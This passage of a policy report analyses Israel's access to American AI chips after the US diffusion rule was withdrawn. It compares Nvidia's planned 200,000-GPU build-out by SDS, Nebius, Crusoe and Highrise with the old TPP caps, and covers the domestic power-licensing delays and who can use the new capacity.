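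Israel does not appear to have passed the legislation by December 2026. The Economy Ministry said in January 2025 that it was developing "legislative tools", but later agreements still treat protection against leaks as work to be done. Preventing unauthorised transfers of technology was a central aim of the San Francisco Declaration, which Israel signed on 15 November 2026, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). Erez Askal, head of the National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office, praised the declaration as a form of "Collaborative Sovereignty".

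One of the declaration's five working groups will deal with technology security. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the text does not name China or specify how governments will carry it out. Israel currently has full access to chips and has given little more than promises. If Washington still wants an Israeli law against leaks to China, the technology security group would be a natural place to ask for one.

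The United Arab Emirates had more difficulty getting chips but gained a firmer legal basis for access. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes how disputes within the Trump administration held up the promised chips until the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in a rule of 14 July 2026. For the next four months, the Emirates could rely on a published regulation, while Israel still depended on BIS's decision not to enforce one.

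### The national supercomputer and the first large clusters

The national supercomputer that worried the Knesset in January 2025 opened to applicants on 18 January 2026. The Israel Innovation Authority, a state agency that funds research and development, had held a competitive tender and chosen Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, to build the system and provide access to it. The authority invited companies and academics to apply for time at below-market prices, and it plans to allocate 1,000 B200 chips over the coming years.

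Ziv Katzir, the head of the national AI programme, had told the Knesset to expect twice as many processors. At about 36,000 TPP each, the 1,000 chips total about 36 million TPP, less than 5% of the old cap, so American limits had little to do with the project's delays.

Private companies built larger systems. In late 2025, Nebius launched a commercial cloud using Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. In Nebius's announcement, Nvidia's director for Israel called it the country's largest Blackwell cloud. SDS, an Israeli data-centre company owned by Yossi Sheinfeld, built a cluster with the Israeli firm Vast Data at Beit Yehoshua, north of Tel Aviv. The cluster now has 4,000 Blackwell chips, which would have used about 18% of the cap if they are B200s.

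CTech reported that SDS would open its system to start-ups and academic researchers. Until then, they had mostly used supercomputers abroad, often struggling to get enough time on them. Nvidia's Israel-1 was the country's fastest supercomputer in early 2025, but Nvidia kept it mainly for itself and selected partners.

Nvidia has also expanded its own facilities. In January 2025 it was spending over $500 million on a data centre at Mevo Carmel. eWeek's *Nvidia Plans $1.5B Investment in Israeli Data Center Facility* describes a project three times as expensive, and puts the potential capacity of all data centres in the area at 100 megawatts. In July 2025 Nvidia began looking for land for a new campus with thousands of employees, and the northern town of Kiryat Tivon became the leading candidate. These investments help keep engineering jobs in Israel, but they do less for Israeli companies that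 need computing power if Nvidia reserves the larger data centre for its own engineers, as it planned for the original.

### The announcement of 30 November 2026

The new plan is mainly for outside customers. Nvidia announced that Crusoe, Highrise AI, Nebius and SDS AI would deploy more than 200,000 GPUs from its Blackwell generation and the following one, Rubin, in phases through 2030. The companies will also install Nvidia's central processors and its Spectrum and Quantum networking equipment, which Nvidia's Israeli teams helped develop.

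The table combines information from two articles. The Jerusalem Post's *New Nvidia 'AI factory' announced in Israel with 200,000 AI GPUs* gives each operator's plans, and Globes' *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026) describes the companies and their landlords.

| Operator | Based in | Planned chips | Premises | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDS AI | Israel | 100,000 GPUs by 2029, including 30,240 Rubins in 2027 | Its own data centres | 4,000 Blackwells installed |
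| Nebius | Netherlands | Tens of thousands of Blackwells and Rubins | Leased from Mega Or, with over 200 megawatts under contract | First Blackwells running since about late 2025 |
| Crusoe | United States | Tens of thousands of Rubins | Local data-centre partners | Planned |
| Highrise AI | Canada | Blackwells and Rubins, number not announced | With Kardan, an Israeli infrastructure company | Planned |

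Globes estimates that the deals are worth $25 billion to $30 billion and will need 450 to 500 megawatts of power. Nvidia gave no total price. Nvidia says the deals cover more than 200,000 GPUs, with central processors in addition. Globes estimates more than 150,000 GPUs and tens of thousands of central processors, which suggests that it counted both towards the 200,000.

Most of the 200,000 chips are still on order or only planned. Nvidia describes the build-out as already under way, which is true of Nebius and SDS, though even SDS has installed only 4% of its intended total. In November, Nebius took up an option to lease another 67 megawatts from Mega Or.

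The four companies very probably needed no American approval. None is based in a restricted country, and Israel was exempt in practice before 19 November 2026 and almost certainly in law afterwards. Globes' Hebrew edition reports that the companies signed the agreements without government involvement. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), a Dow Jones report, mentions no American approval for Israel, though its headline could suggest one by adding Israel's chips to those Washington had approved for Qatar a week earlier.

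### How much the old rule would have allowed

The 200,000 GPUs are four times the cap of 50,000 H100s by number of chips. The chip count understates the difference because BIS set the cap in TPP and the new chips are much faster than H100s. If all 200,000 were only as fast as B200s, they would total 7.2 billion TPP, or nine times the cap of 790 million. If they were as fast as GB300s, at about 60,000 TPP each, they would total 12 billion, or 15 times the cap. With Globes's lower figure of 150,000 GPUs, the B200 estimate falls to just under seven times the cap.

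Many of the chips will be Rubins, which should raise the total further. Nvidia cites a test in which a Rubin system ran an AI model with ten times the output per megawatt of an earlier Blackwell system. That figure measures efficiency and cannot be converted into TPP.

The comparison with the cap still somewhat overstates how restrictive the old rule was. The cap ran only to the end of 2027, while the build-out continues to 2030, and BIS had not set limits for the years after 2027. The cap also did not apply to approved data-centre operators, and all four companies would have had good reason to seek approval.

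The cap would probably not have kept anyone in Israel from getting chips before 2027. Globes estimates that the new deals will increase the number of GPUs for local AI work 20-fold, which implies that Israel has about 10,000 now. If these were all B200s and had all counted toward the cap, they would have used 46% of it with a year left. This fits Katzir's relaxed forecast, although the estimate may leave out chips that belong to Nvidia or the army.

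SDS would have run into difficulty in 2027, when its order of 30,240 Rubins would have exceeded the whole country cap by 38% even if the chips were no faster than B200s. As an Israeli company, SDS would have needed national VEU status, with an allowance of 5.06 billion TPP from January 2027. The order and SDS's existing chips would together have fitted within that allowance unless each Rubin had a TPP above roughly 160,000, more than two and a half times that of a GB300.

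Nebius, Crusoe and Highrise are based in countries that were in Tier 1, so they could have applied for universal VEU status and kept up to 7% of their computing power in Israel. That limit suited large companies such as Amazon much better than smaller cloud companies with large plans for one country. Nebius would have needed about 2.9 gigawatts of similar chips worldwide to fill 200 megawatts in Israel.

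The next table gives a rough estimate of how much all this would have allowed by the end of 2027. The figures for the three foreign companies are based on the assumption that each owned the equivalent of a million H100s worldwide, which is generous, especially for Highrise.

| Route | Ceiling in TPP | In B200s | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country cap | 790 million | 22,000 | Licences for large orders |
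| SDS as a national VEU | 5.06 billion | 141,000 | BIS approval, and probably an agreement between governments |
| Three foreign operators as universal VEUs | 3.3 billion | 92,000 | BIS approval for each |
| Total | 9.2 billion | 255,000 | All of the above |

The Biden administration's rule could therefore have allowed Israel between 22,000 and about 255,000 B200s, or fewer chips of a faster type. The higher number would provide more than the 7.2 billion TPP estimated for the build-out using B200s, and most of the new chips are not due by 2027. In principle, Israel could have carried out much of this expansion under the rule.

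However, more than half of the higher total depends on SDS. If BIS had required an arrangement between the two governments, the January 2026 partnership might not have been firm enough to qualify. If they had failed to agree, the largest Israeli operator would have had to compete with everyone else for the rest of the cap.

### What became of the fears of early 2025

The withdrawal removed the risk of long waits for American licences, which Israelis had feared, but data-centre builders now face a domestic licensing delay. According to Globes, Israel's electricity regulator stopped issuing licences to data-centre developers in July 2026 and had not resumed by the end of November. SDS has asked for grid connections at four sites, each needing between 180 and 875 megawatts, but Globes expects only one or two to be built. A power shortage could easily hold back the 2030 plan more than the US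 rule would have.

The fear that foreign cloud companies would build elsewhere has not come true. Highrise is entering Israel for the first time, Crusoe and Nebius are expanding, and Microsoft and Google are customers of SDS's data centre at Modi'in. The withdrawal probably made these decisions easier, since none of the companies has to count its Israeli chips against a limit. It is unlikely to have been the main cause, because the companies signed the new agreements more than a year later, when demand for AI computing had grown greatly.

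It is harder to tell whether founders left because of the rule. There is no reliable count of Israelis who started AI companies abroad in response to it, and founders had only four months to react. Alon Yariv sold his Israeli start-up to the American company Crusoe and now runs Crusoe's business from Israel as its country manager. Israeli founders often follow this path, and his sale had no obvious connection to chip licences.

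The Defense Ministry had worried about telling Washington how it used its chips. That concern no longer applies to ordinary purchases, which do not require a licence. The deeper worry about dependence remains, because the chips are still American and the Commerce Secretary can add Israel to the list of countries that need a licence. The new data centres do not change that dependence. Nvidia lists cybersecurity, healthcare, robotics and business software among their uses but does not mention the armed forces, which would probably want to run their most secret work on their own machines.

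### Who will be able to use the new capacity

Nvidia and its partners name Israeli start-ups, companies and researchers as the intended users of the computing power, but nobody has announced a share reserved for them or a price. The operators are commercial businesses and can rent it to whoever pays most.

Some of the computing capacity will certainly go to foreign customers. SDS wants "global AI companies" to train their next models in its Israeli data centres, and Nebius already serves Microsoft and Meta. A large foreign customer could fill an entire site for years, which would help the operator repay its loans but leave no capacity there for Israeli users such as universities.

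The cheapest computing power will remain scarce. The Innovation Authority's 1,000 discounted B200s equal only 0.5% of the GPU count in the new plan. Researchers who do not get time on them will still have to pay commercial rates, though they will have more local suppliers to choose from.

Israeli companies that want to train very large models stand to gain the most, because they no longer face the Diffusion Rule's limit on renting chips for models of 10²⁶ operations or more. The 30,240 chips in SDS's order for 2027 could train a 10²⁶-operation model in about six weeks, even if they were only as fast as B200s and ran at 40% of their peak speed. An Israeli developer could rent them if it can outbid the foreign companies that SDS hopes to attract.
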